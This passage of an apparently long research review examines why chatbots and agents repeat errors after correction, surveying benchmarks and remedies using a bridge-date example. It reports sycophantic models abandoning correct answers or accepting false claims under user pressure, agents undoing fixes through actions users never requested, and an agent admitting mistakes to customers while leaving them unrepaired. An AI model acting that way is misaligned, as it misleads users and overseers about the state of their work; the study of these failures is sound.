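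Laban expects larger losses when real users change their minds during a conversation. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* gives limited support for this, because the rejected changes in its tests did much less harm than spreading the task over several messages.

### Consistency with earlier replies

Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* is a benchmark that scores the last reply in a conversation of several turns. Its items fall into four categories:

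- **Instruction retention:** the model follows an instruction from the first message throughout the conversation.
- **Inference memory:** it uses relevant details that the user mentioned earlier.
- **Versioned editing:** it revises a piece of work over several rounds.
- **Self-coherence:** it stays reasonably consistent with its own earlier replies and doesn't agree with the user unconditionally.

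Consistency is a poor goal once a model has contradicted itself for a good reason, even though self-coherence sounds like the right category for the bridge example. One reply in the bridge transcript gives 1932 and another gives 1935, so an answer of 18 is consistent with the first and an answer of 15 with the second. An item could test for a repeated error only if its author had decided in advance to count the withdrawn answer as a failure.

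The scoring method would suit such an item well. People write a yes-or-no question for each conversation, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts, and another model answers it by reading only the final reply. The model's verdicts matched those of experienced human raters 93% of the time with these questions, but only 36% when it had to read the whole conversation and judge without one.

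Scores have risen quickly. Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran (2026), in *MultiChallenge Update*, reported in March that Gemini 3 Pro led with 65.67%, followed closely by two versions of GPT-5, and wondered whether about 66% might be a soft ceiling for current methods. By October, Scale Labs listed three models well above that level:

| Model | Score (%) | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 81.95 | 4.16 |
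| Gemini 4 Argon | 78.70 | 5.30 |
| Muse Spark | 75.52 | 4.05 |

The margins overlap, so the order of the three is uncertain.

These overall scores can hide weaknesses in the skills most relevant to repeated errors. In March, Gupta and colleagues found that models had improved most at following instructions and remembering details, while self-coherence and versioned editing remained difficult. The best score for versioned editing was 57.5%, and the average was about 38.5%. A model has many opportunities to repeat old errors when editing. For example, after correcting a date in one draft, it can copy the wrong date from an earlier draft. The October list doesn't give separate scores for the four categories, so it is unclear whether the new top-scoring models have improved at editing.

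Reasoning has helped some models on this benchmark but not all. GPT-5.1 scored 63.41% with reasoning and 51.23% in its faster version. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.02% without reasoning and 37.15% with maximum reasoning. Scale Labs does not explain why Claude scored lower with reasoning.

These percentages don't describe ordinary conversations, because the benchmark includes only items that at least three of six leading models from 2024 failed.

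### Questioning a wrong answer

Linguists use *repair* to mean how people deal with misunderstandings and mistakes in conversation. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, a paper by researchers at Bielefeld University, tests how five models respond when a user starts a repair, using 2,511 mathematics problems that have an answer and 2,600 that don't. One unanswerable problem involves 16 rows with −6 crayons in each, and Claude calculated a total of −96.

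Each conversation had four turns: the problem, the model's answer, a challenge from the user and the model's second answer. The researchers tried three challenges on every problem:

1. "Are you sure?"
2. "Are you sure that … is correct?", with the model's answer filled in.
3. "Shouldn't it be 36?"

They chose 36 because it was not the right answer to any of the answerable problems. They then sorted the second answers into correct answers, old errors and new errors.

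The next table shows how often four of the models repeated their wrong answer after a challenge. Each range covers the three challenges.

| Model | Old error on answerable problems (%) | Old error on unanswerable problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.6 to 73.1 | 73.1 to 76.7 |
| Phi-4 | 75.0 to 82.1 | 76.7 to 92.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.9 to 58.8 | 43.0 to 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | at most 38 | 43.5 to 51.2 |

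DeepSeek's limit is 38% because it fixed 62% to 70% of its wrong answers to answerable problems. Claude answered 98% of those problems correctly at first, so its figures are based on only about 50 mistakes, and the highest and lowest in the table differ by a single problem.

On the answerable problems, the wording of the challenge had little effect on most of these models, but it had a much larger effect on the fifth, Mistral 7B. When the user repeated Mistral's wrong answer and asked whether it was correct, Mistral fixed 62.1% of its mistakes on these problems. When the user suggested 36, Mistral replaced 78.9% of its mistakes with a new wrong answer, so it kept at most 21.1% of them. On the unanswerable problems, it kept about 40% of its old errors when the user only expressed doubt.

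Claude also reacted to the suggestion of 36, mainly on the unanswerable problems. It fixed only 13% of its mistakes on those problems after that suggestion, compared with 34.0% to 45.9% after the other challenges, and gave a new wrong answer 38.6% of the time.

A model can repeat few of its old errors simply because it changes its answers easily. When challenged, DeepSeek abandoned between 31% and 43% of its right answers to the answerable problems. GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its right answers but also rarely gave up a wrong one.

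In most of the old errors in this experiment, the model probably just stood by its answer, since the user offered no evidence against it. Some old errors may have followed an apology, much like the bridge example, but the rates don't separate those cases because the researchers sorted replies only by their final answers. The conversation also ended with the second answer, so a correction that would have failed one turn later still counted as a success.

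On the unanswerable problems, models did often point out that something was wrong and then give a number anyway. When Claude wrongly gave a number, it also mentioned that something was wrong with the problem 69.7% of the time, compared with 60.4% for GPT-4o and 42.2% for Phi-4. These are rough estimates, because they come from a simple automatic classifier that was right in only 75% of test cases.

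### Accepting and rejecting the same statement

A University of Arizona team led by the cardiologist Marvin Slepian tested seven models in longer conversations in which the user kept making false statements. The models are all old by now and include GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B. The study appeared in *Scientific Reports*, and the university describes it in Kelley's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*.

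Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement during one conversation, which the researchers call *reverberation*. In the bridge conversation, the model would be reverberating if it answered 1935, then 1932, then 1935 again.

Four of the models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, corrected all their errors when given a second chance. This tests only whether a model can produce the right answer once. A model that repeats errors it has acknowledged could pass the test and still fail if the user returned to the subject a few messages later.

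In the conversations that showed reverberation, the user kept repeating the false claim, so a model may have returned to it out of sycophancy. That explanation doesn't apply to the bridge conversation, where the user argues for the right date and then asks a neutral question. Kelley doesn't report how often reverberation occurred or which models showed it, so the finding shows only that models can alternate in this way.

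All seven models were more likely to accept misinformation about obscure subjects. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm false statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least.

### Corrections that agents undo

*SecondChance*, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, starts with real mistakes made by AI agents. Ten openly available models produced 4,568 attempts at tasks in three simulated environments. In τ²-bench, an agent serves customers of a phone company or a bank, and a simulated customer responds to its actions. In BFCL, the user's requests follow a fixed script. In AppWorld, the agent works with the data in someone's personal apps.

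A typical mistake is switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. The system reports that the change succeeded, so the agent gets no sign of the error.

The researchers selected 129 mistakes and saved the conversation and the state of the environment immediately after each one. They then let other models continue from that point with one of four levels of help:

- no help
- a note that an earlier action was a mistake
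- a note that identified the action
- a description of the mistake and a plan for repairing it

Across 5,760 runs, the agents had corrected the mistake by the end of only about 2% of runs at each of the first three levels. A repair plan raised the figure to 11%. Some of the mistakes were impossible to fix, but of the 57 with a known solution, 12 were never corrected by any model.

The register entry contains the right answer, so showing it to a chatbot is more like giving it a repair plan than a simple notice. The bridge example is therefore best compared with the runs that included a plan.

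#### How long the corrections lasted

The next table shows how often agents undid a correction. The first three rows come from the main study. The next four come from runs in which the researchers tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol three times on each of 37 mistakes with known solutions. These seven rows all cover runs with a repair plan. In the last row, the software made the correction before the agent continued.

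| Runs | Corrected at some point | Later undone | Share undone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, BFCL | 84 | 13 | 15.5 |
| All models, τ²-bench | 58 | 4 | 6.9 |
| Open models, AppWorld | 26 | 1 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5, BFCL | 45 | 6 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.5, τ²-bench | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, BFCL | 48 | 6 | 12.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, τ²-bench | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Correction made by the software, BFCL | 180 | 20 | 11.1 |

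These small counts are the most direct evidence on how long corrections last, because *SecondChance* confirms that the agent has corrected the mistake and then records what it does during the rest of the task. The Bielefeld conversations, by contrast, end with the revised answer, and those of Laban and colleagues end with the first correct one.

The counts are too low for precise comparisons. If the runs were independent, 13 of 84 would be consistent with a true rate from about 8% to 23%, and 1 of 26 with a rate from almost zero to about 20%. The real uncertainty is larger because different models worked on the same mistakes, so the runs are not fully independent.

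In BFCL, recent models undid their corrections at about the same rate as the whole group, so newer models have not clearly solved the problem there. Agents also undid 20 of the 180 corrections that the software had made for them, although they had access to both the corrected state and the steps that produced it. In 17 of those runs, the mistake was still there at the end. The agents had not made these repairs themselves, so the failures must have come from what they did afterwards rather than from a weak or partial repair.

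Ten of the 13 undone corrections in the first row came from openly available models. In all ten, the agent lost the correction after taking actions the user had not requested, and in nine the agent never restored it. A chatbot that only answers questions has fewer ways to undo a correction by accident.

#### Admitting a mistake and leaving it in place

The researchers also recorded whether agents in τ²-bench told the customer about the mistake. On the 18 mistakes with a known solution, when a repair plan was available, gpt-oss-20b told the customer in 61% of runs but corrected none of the mistakes. Qwen3-4B told the customer in 67% of runs and corrected 17%. A model judged whether the agent had told the customer, and nobody checked those judgements, but gpt-oss-20b's gap between telling the customer and correcting the mistake is too large for small scoring errors to explain.

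gpt-oss-20b also made another change to the affected account or phone line in 26% of the runs where it never corrected the mistake, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 25%. Some of those changes turned roaming on again for the same wrong line. The researchers didn't judge whether every further change was a mistake, and they don't report how many came after an admission. Counting those would have given something very close to a repeat rate.

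Without a repair plan, GPT-6.1 Sol told the customer about the mistake in 74% of its runs on these 18 mistakes, while no other model in the main study did so in more than 6%. When it had a plan but failed to correct the mistake, it made no further changes to the affected account or line.

#### The missing repeat rate

None of these evaluations reports a repeat rate for the leading models of late 2026. The closest figure is GPT-6.1 Sol's 6 undone corrections out of 48 in BFCL. As an estimate of the repeat rate, it is too high in some respects and too low in others.

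Most agents in *SecondChance* inherited a mistake that another model had made. As with a planted error, the agent may not have been likely to make that mistake itself, which would make a correction easier to keep. But the count also includes corrections that an agent undid through a careless action unrelated to the original mistake. The researchers also count corrections whether or not the agent admitted a mistake. A chatbot's repeat rate could therefore be higher or lower than 12.5%, and the zero out of 49 in τ²-bench shows how much the rate can depend on the task, even for one model.

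## What reduces repeated errors

There is no repeat rate for the leading models, so no one knows how much any remedy lowers it. Researchers have tested remedies on related problems, such as misread requests, mistakes planted in documents and false claims in an agent's saved notes. Most of the remedies either remove the wrong answer from the context or make the right one more prominent. None of them changes the weights, so the model may still be more likely to give the wrong date, 1932, whenever the right one is missing from the context.

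### Changing the transcript

In *Mutable Transcripts*, Barry and Hines (2026) asked 17 people how they usually corrected a chatbot. Sixteen said they sent a follow-up message, which leaves the wrong answer in the context. Only six said they edited an earlier message, and four said they started a new chat.

Existing products give users some control over the conversation history. Gemini lets them edit only their latest message, according to Barry and Hines, while ChatGPT and Claude let them edit any earlier message and continue from there in a new branch. In the bridge conversation, the user could add the register entry to the first question. The new branch would then contain 1935 and not 1932, but it would also lose the later exchanges about tolls and traffic.

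Barry and Hines built a prototype that lets users revise a conversation's history. The user switches to an "Edit History" mode and describes a change in ordinary language. The software sends the request and the whole transcript to Gemini 2.5, which rewrites the messages on both sides, and the new version replaces the old one. In one task, participants asked about Ireland's GDP in 2021, then changed the country to Iceland and the year to 2022. In an ordinary chat, each change added another message and answer. With the prototype, the edited transcript read as if they had asked about Iceland in 2022 from the start.

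The researchers compared three sample chats with edited versions of the same chats. The ordinary chats averaged eight turns and 581 tokens, and 71% of those tokens were in turns that a later correction had replaced. The edited versions averaged four turns and 238 tokens. Participants preferred editing on all five rating scales, including their confidence that the chatbot would follow the corrected information later. But Barry and Hines didn't test whether it did, so the study doesn't show that editing improves later answers.

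Editing can also remove useful information, as some participants noticed, and a model may misunderstand the request or miss a passage that needs changing. The rewriting model also has to supply new content, such as Iceland's GDP, so it can replace an old error with a new one. This is less likely in the bridge conversation, because the user supplied the date. Rewriting the whole conversation takes longer as it grows, and erases the record of what the model originally wrote. Barry and Hines suggest previews, an undo function and a version history.

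#### Letting software manage the history

Users can only edit out mistakes they have noticed. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* proposes a system called AC3 that looks for them before the chatbot replies. A separate model, the analyser, does most of the work:

1. It reads only the user's messages and writes down what the user wants.
2. It compares that description with the assistant's earlier replies and lists what they got right and wrong.
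3. The software either adds this analysis to the conversation or replaces the conversation with the description and the work that the analyser judged correct.

The software withholds the assistant's replies from the analyser in the first step because they can cause errors in its analysis too, and instructing it to ignore them didn't solve the problem. In the bridge conversation, the analyser would extract 1935 from the user's message and then detect that the assistant's first answer conflicts with it.

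The researchers tested AC3 on tasks in which the user reveals the requirements a few at a time. They chose difficult conversations and regenerated only the last reply. The table shows the percentage of replies that were right.

| Model | Full transcript | Assistant's replies deleted | Analysis added | Conversation rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4 | 74.5 | 77.0 | 77.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.3 | 69.5 | 67.0 | 68.4 |
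| Kimi-K2.6 | 60.4 | 68.2 | 73.8 | 74.3 |

Adding the analysis worked almost as well as rebuilding the conversation, even though it left every old reply in place. With GPT-5-mini, rebuilding did 5 to 16 percentage points better on programming and database tasks, but most of those figures come from single runs on about 20 conversations. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from clearly restating what the user wants, and a smaller, less certain part from removing the old replies.

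Rebuilding also helped on the full set of database conversations described earlier, not just the difficult cases, raising GPT-5.4-mini's score from 56.1% to 75.7%. Having a model summarise the history faithfully instead didn't help. The score was 53.3% or lower, and the model pointed out no assistant mistakes in any of 340 summaries. Compaction is therefore a poor way to remove an error, because a summariser that isn't checking for mistakes will tend to pass them on.

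AC3 was less successful when the assistant's messages contained information that the user's did not. On the simulated calls to a phone company, adding the analysis lowered the three models' success rates from 68–79% to 47–58%. A cautious form of rebuilding lowered them to 58–72%, although that drop could have been due to chance.

Rebuilding a conversation also removes useful text. It eliminated a planted false statement in 123 of 126 conversations, but in a separate test it kept only five of 66 passages that the assistant had written naturally, and none of those that had helped the model answer correctly. If a search tool rather than the user had supplied the register entry, rebuilding the bridge conversation might remove the register's date, 1935, along with the mistaken 1932. AC3 also requires two or three extra model calls for each turn it analyses.

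#### Finding where the error entered

Sometimes a user can see that a result is wrong but not which earlier misunderstanding caused it. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents a method called Loci for this situation. It treats a conversation as a series of interpretations, each of which rules out some of the things the user might want. In the paper's example, a user looking for a flight says "not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant wrongly excludes every flight that leaves after six, so every flight it proposes from then on will be wrong.

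When the user rejects a proposal, Loci gives each earlier interpretation a score:

score of an interpretation = total probability of the options it rules out

In an invented example, the assistant has assumed that the user wants a direct flight that leaves before 6 p.m. and costs less than $300. After the rejection, three flights remain plausible. The first has a 60% chance of being the right one and conflicts only with the departure time. The second has a 30% chance and conflicts only with the price. The third has a 10% chance and conflicts with both the departure time and the requirement for a direct flight. Adding the chances of the flights that conflict with each assumption gives the departure time a score of 70%, the price 30% and the direct flight 10%. The scores total more than 100% because the third flight conflicts with two assumptions.

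Loci then acts on the highest score. If the score is very high, Loci drops that interpretation without asking the user. If it is moderate, Loci asks the user to confirm the interpretation, and if it is low, the conversation continues unchanged.

The researchers tested this with games of Twenty Questions in which they sometimes made the assistant misread an answer. When misreadings were most frequent, the step Loci ranked as the most likely mistake was a misreading in 74.4% of failed games, compared with 62.8% for a simpler method that assumes a single mistake.

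In another version, Llama 3.1 8B asked its own questions and made its own mistakes. After its first wrong guess, it needed a combined average of 8.1 more questions, checks and wrong guesses with Loci, compared with 20.2 when the software checked the most recent interpretations first and 41.8 when it started again from scratch. Loci also did better than asking Llama to find its own misreadings, which fits the earlier evidence that models often overlook errors in their own text.

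Restarting takes more exchanges when the user has more to explain again. In dialogues about hotel and other bookings, where one question could recover each requirement, restarting took 3.2 extra exchanges and Loci took 2.6. Dropping an interpretation without checking it can also add many exchanges. In a version of the game with 200 bird species, always dropping the most suspect interpretation took 217 extra exchanges on average, while always checking it first took 22.

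Loci requires a complete list of what the user might want, which is practical for flights but not for an essay. It also assumes that the user's wishes don't change. Loci isn't needed in the bridge conversation, because the register entry already shows which claim is wrong. It would be more useful if the user had noticed an impossible anniversary in a long timeline but didn't know which date caused it.

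### Starting again

A new chat removes the wrong answer completely, provided the user doesn't copy it over. The user should bring the corrected facts, the evidence for them and any work worth keeping. For the bridge, the opening message might be:

> The county's register of bridges gives 1935 as the year this bridge opened. Use that year for any date or age. How old was the bridge in 1950?

The register entry is essential. In Tran's tests, fresh chats without the right answer repaired almost no errors.

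Starting a fresh context doesn't always help, even when it includes the right information. In *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026), twelve AI agents prepared short briefs about events and supplies after a misleading report had circulated among them. Boots compared agents that kept their earlier dialogue with agents that received the same current information in a fresh context. He expected the fresh contexts to do better, but the agents with fresh contexts made 57 correct decisions out of 120, compared with 62 for those that kept their dialogue.

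After adjustment for the number of comparisons, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.606), and Boots treats the question as unresolved. The 120 decisions in each group also came from only 30 starting situations, so they provide less information than 120 independent tests would. All the agents ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model that got about half the decisions wrong either way, which suggests that much of its difficulty had nothing to do with the old dialogue. Boots suggests that earlier dialogue may also help an agent understand its task.

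#### Reviewing in a separate session

A user can also keep the original conversation and use a new one only for checking. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes a procedure in which the user copies the finished text into a new session, without the conversation that produced it, and asks for a review of its facts, consistency and completeness. The user then uses the findings to make changes in the original conversation or in another new one.

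Song tested this on 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the pieces and reviewed them in four ways.

| Type of review | Planted errors found (%) | Findings that matched a planted error (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, finished text only | 27.1 | 31.5 | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | 28.3 | 26.2 | 27.1 |
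| New session, with the original request | 21.8 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 22.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

F1 combines the other two measures into one score. The first version of the paper reported that the new session with only the finished text was significantly better than every alternative. Song later excluded one of the three runs of the single same-session review because he could not verify its records. Without that run, the new session's lead over a single review in the same session was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.26), but its lead over a second review in the same session remained significant (p = 0.004).

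So a user who has already asked for one review should probably ask for the next in a new session. But every method missed more than 70% of the planted errors, and a reviewer can't find a mistake it has no way to check. For example, "The bridge was 18 years old in 1950" is a consistent sentence, and a reviewer would need the register entry to work out that the correct age is 15.

### Restating the correction

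The easiest remedy is to keep a short list of corrected facts and send it with every request. Two findings support this approach. With AC3, adding a statement of what the user wanted worked almost as well as removing the old replies. In Serval's counting task, repeating the correct count in every message worked far more reliably than a single reminder.

A list works only if someone maintains it, because a wrong entry would affect every later answer. A long list also takes up room and may not prevent mistakes, as Meiklejohn's experience suggests. The drop in performance on the phone calls shows that even a relevant analysis can do harm if the software adds it at every turn. Users should therefore limit the list to facts that matter for the current task and place it near the question, so the model doesn't have to find it far back in the conversation.

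#### What a correction should mention

Corrections work better when they also list what else the error has affected. Boots warned all twelve agents in each network about a misleading report, using either a plain warning or one that also listed the later reports that had reused it. Across 30 networks, 14.4% of decisions (52 of 360) remained wrong with the plain warning, compared with 8.1% (29 of 360) with the list. With the list, the agents also corrected 36 of 63 faulty reports instead of 16. Every agent received a warning in both versions, so the number of agents warned can't explain these differences, but Boots acknowledges that the extra length or detail of the notices could explain some of the improvement.

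Listing the affected work doesn't require repeating the old value, which made a small model more likely to return to it in some of Guo and colleagues' tests. A good correction would be:

> The bridge opened in 1935, according to the county register. Update its age, the anniversary timeline and the photo caption to match.

This gives the right year, the source and the work that depends on it.

#### Telling the model to start over

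A user can also ask the model to discard its old answer and work the problem out again. This helped in Lin and colleagues' small test of misread requests, whereas telling models to forget the earlier values in a long list helped very little. Lin and colleagues' instruction may have helped more because it also told the models to start again from the clarified request. So "Calculate the age from the date in the register" is probably a better instruction than "forget what you said before".

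Reasoning models may do some of this by themselves, as the Qwen3 models apparently did in the running-sum task. Adding "Wait" after an error can help other models, but a developer has to insert the word into the model's unfinished reply, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

### Correcting saved notes

If a product saves notes between conversations, a correction in the chat may leave the note unchanged. Mao, Zhao and colleagues studied this in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), using 1,600 tasks for personal agents that decide what to save. In one task, a user insists that throwing things away is never right and recommends keeping everything under a system called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent records this in the user's profile. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients and doesn't mention the system, but the agent recommends it anyway.

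Sixteen models ran these tasks in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. When an agent had saved the user's claim, its later answers relied on that claim 68.1% of the time, compared with 35.6% when it had saved nothing. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by presenting a passing opinion as settled fact.

The researchers tested several remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. Each correction lasted two turns and came between the original chat and the new one. The table shows how often answers on the same subject still relied on the claim.

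| Correction | Hermes-Agent (%) | OpenClaw (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 37.9 |
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3 | 31.6 |
| The user tells the agent to treat every note as unverified | 27.8 | 29.4 |

Asking the agent to change the note reduced failures about twice as much as retracting the claim. The averages probably understate the effect on bad notes because they include runs where the agent never saved the claim. MiniMax-M3 saved it in fewer than a quarter of runs.

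But about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two turns of requests to correct or delete them. The agents may have added a warning instead of removing the claim, which would explain why failures fell even though most of the claims remained. Checking the notes directly is safer than relying on the agent's assurance that it has fixed them.

Telling the agent to distrust all its notes worked best, but it would also make the agent rely less on correct notes, such as one that gives the bridge's opening year as 1935. Mao and colleagues did not measure how much useful information the agents ignored as a result.

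Preventing a bad note can work as well as editing it later. A strong instruction not to save the claim reduced saving from 22.8% to 14.2% of Hermes-Agent runs, and the overall failure rate fell from 35.3% to 29.3%, about the same as when nothing had been saved. A milder warning had much less effect.

All the claims in this study came from the user, whereas in the bridge example the model itself produced the date 1932. A product that saved the note "the bridge opened in 1932" before the correction would still have the same problem, because the next conversation would begin with that note, while the acknowledgement would appear only in the old one.

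### Challenging the model

Some advice on using chatbots instead recommends arguing with them. It draws on a study by Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which covers 249,834 conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, which supplied the data, the conversations took place in April and May 2026 and came only from users on its Free, Pro and Max plans. About half (49.7%) contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or an invented fact.

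Illingworth (2026), in *I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That*, reports that when users met friction with a model, challenging its reasoning was productive 81.5% of the time, asking for something simpler 80.3%, and correcting one factual error 76.8%. He ranks rephrasing the same request last, with a failure rate of 19.8%.

These figures don't show that challenging the model works best. Rephrasing had a failure rate of 19.8%, so its productive rate could be as high as 80.2%, and it may have worked about as well as the other responses. People also choose their response to suit the problem, so a user who challenges the reasoning may have an easier problem, or know more about the subject, than one who corrects a fact.

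"Productive" is also a loose standard for a correction. The Stanford researchers applied the label when the user and Claude worked through the difficulty and made progress. The bridge conversation would probably count as productive once the model acknowledged its mistake and gave 1935, even if it answered 18 a few messages later.

Some evidence also supports the opposite advice, never to argue with a chatbot. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of conversations about personal guidance when the user pushed back, compared with 9% when the user did not. Personal guidance is very different from a factual question such as the date of a bridge, and people may push back more in conversations that were already going badly. But in Tran's experiment, a bare objection also made Qwen2.5-7B abandon far more right answers than wrong ones. A long argument also carries the risk that both sides keep repeating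 the wrong date.

Challenging the model works better when the challenge is specific. "Are you sure?" gives the model no new information, while "Which opening year did you use to get 18?" prompts it to write down the step that contains the error, so the user can compare that year with the register. It is reasonable to make one such challenge and include the evidence. If the error comes back, more argument is unlikely to help, and the user would do better to edit the conversation or start a new one.

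### Applying the remedies to the bridge conversation

Each remedy changes what the model reads before it calculates the bridge's age. The table matches the remedies to the possible causes of the error. Apart from the evidence already given for each remedy, these matches are inferences, because nobody has tested the remedies on the same set of acknowledged errors.

| Possible cause | Remedy | What the model reads before it answers |
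|---|---|---|
| The old answer competes with the correction | Edit the first question or start a new chat | The register entry, with no mention of 1932 |
| The correction is far back, or a summary has dropped it | Restate it with the question | The old conversation or summary, then "The county register gives 1935" |
| The weights favour 1932 | Include the evidence whenever the date matters | The register entry, even in a new chat |
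| Other work still uses the old date | List the work that needs to change | The right year and the names of the affected passages |
| A saved note contains 1932 | Replace the note and check the new version | A note that gives 1935 and names the register |
| The model doesn't notice its own mistake | Ask for the working, or review the answer in a new session | The answer and the register entry, without the earlier conversation in the case of a review |

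For a single question, the user can restate the corrected fact, as in "The bridge opened in 1935. How old was it in 1950?" The right year is then in the latest message, and the model only has to subtract. The old answer and the weights could still interfere, but the model no longer has to work out that the correction applies.

The drawback is that the user has to remember the correction for the model. That is easy with one date, but much harder in a project with dozens of corrected facts, where the user may not realise that a request for photo captions depends on one of them. In that case, starting a new chat with a short list of facts and sources is probably worth the effort. The user should still check the first few answers that depend on a corrected date, because a model can calculate from the wrong year even when the right one is in the conversation.
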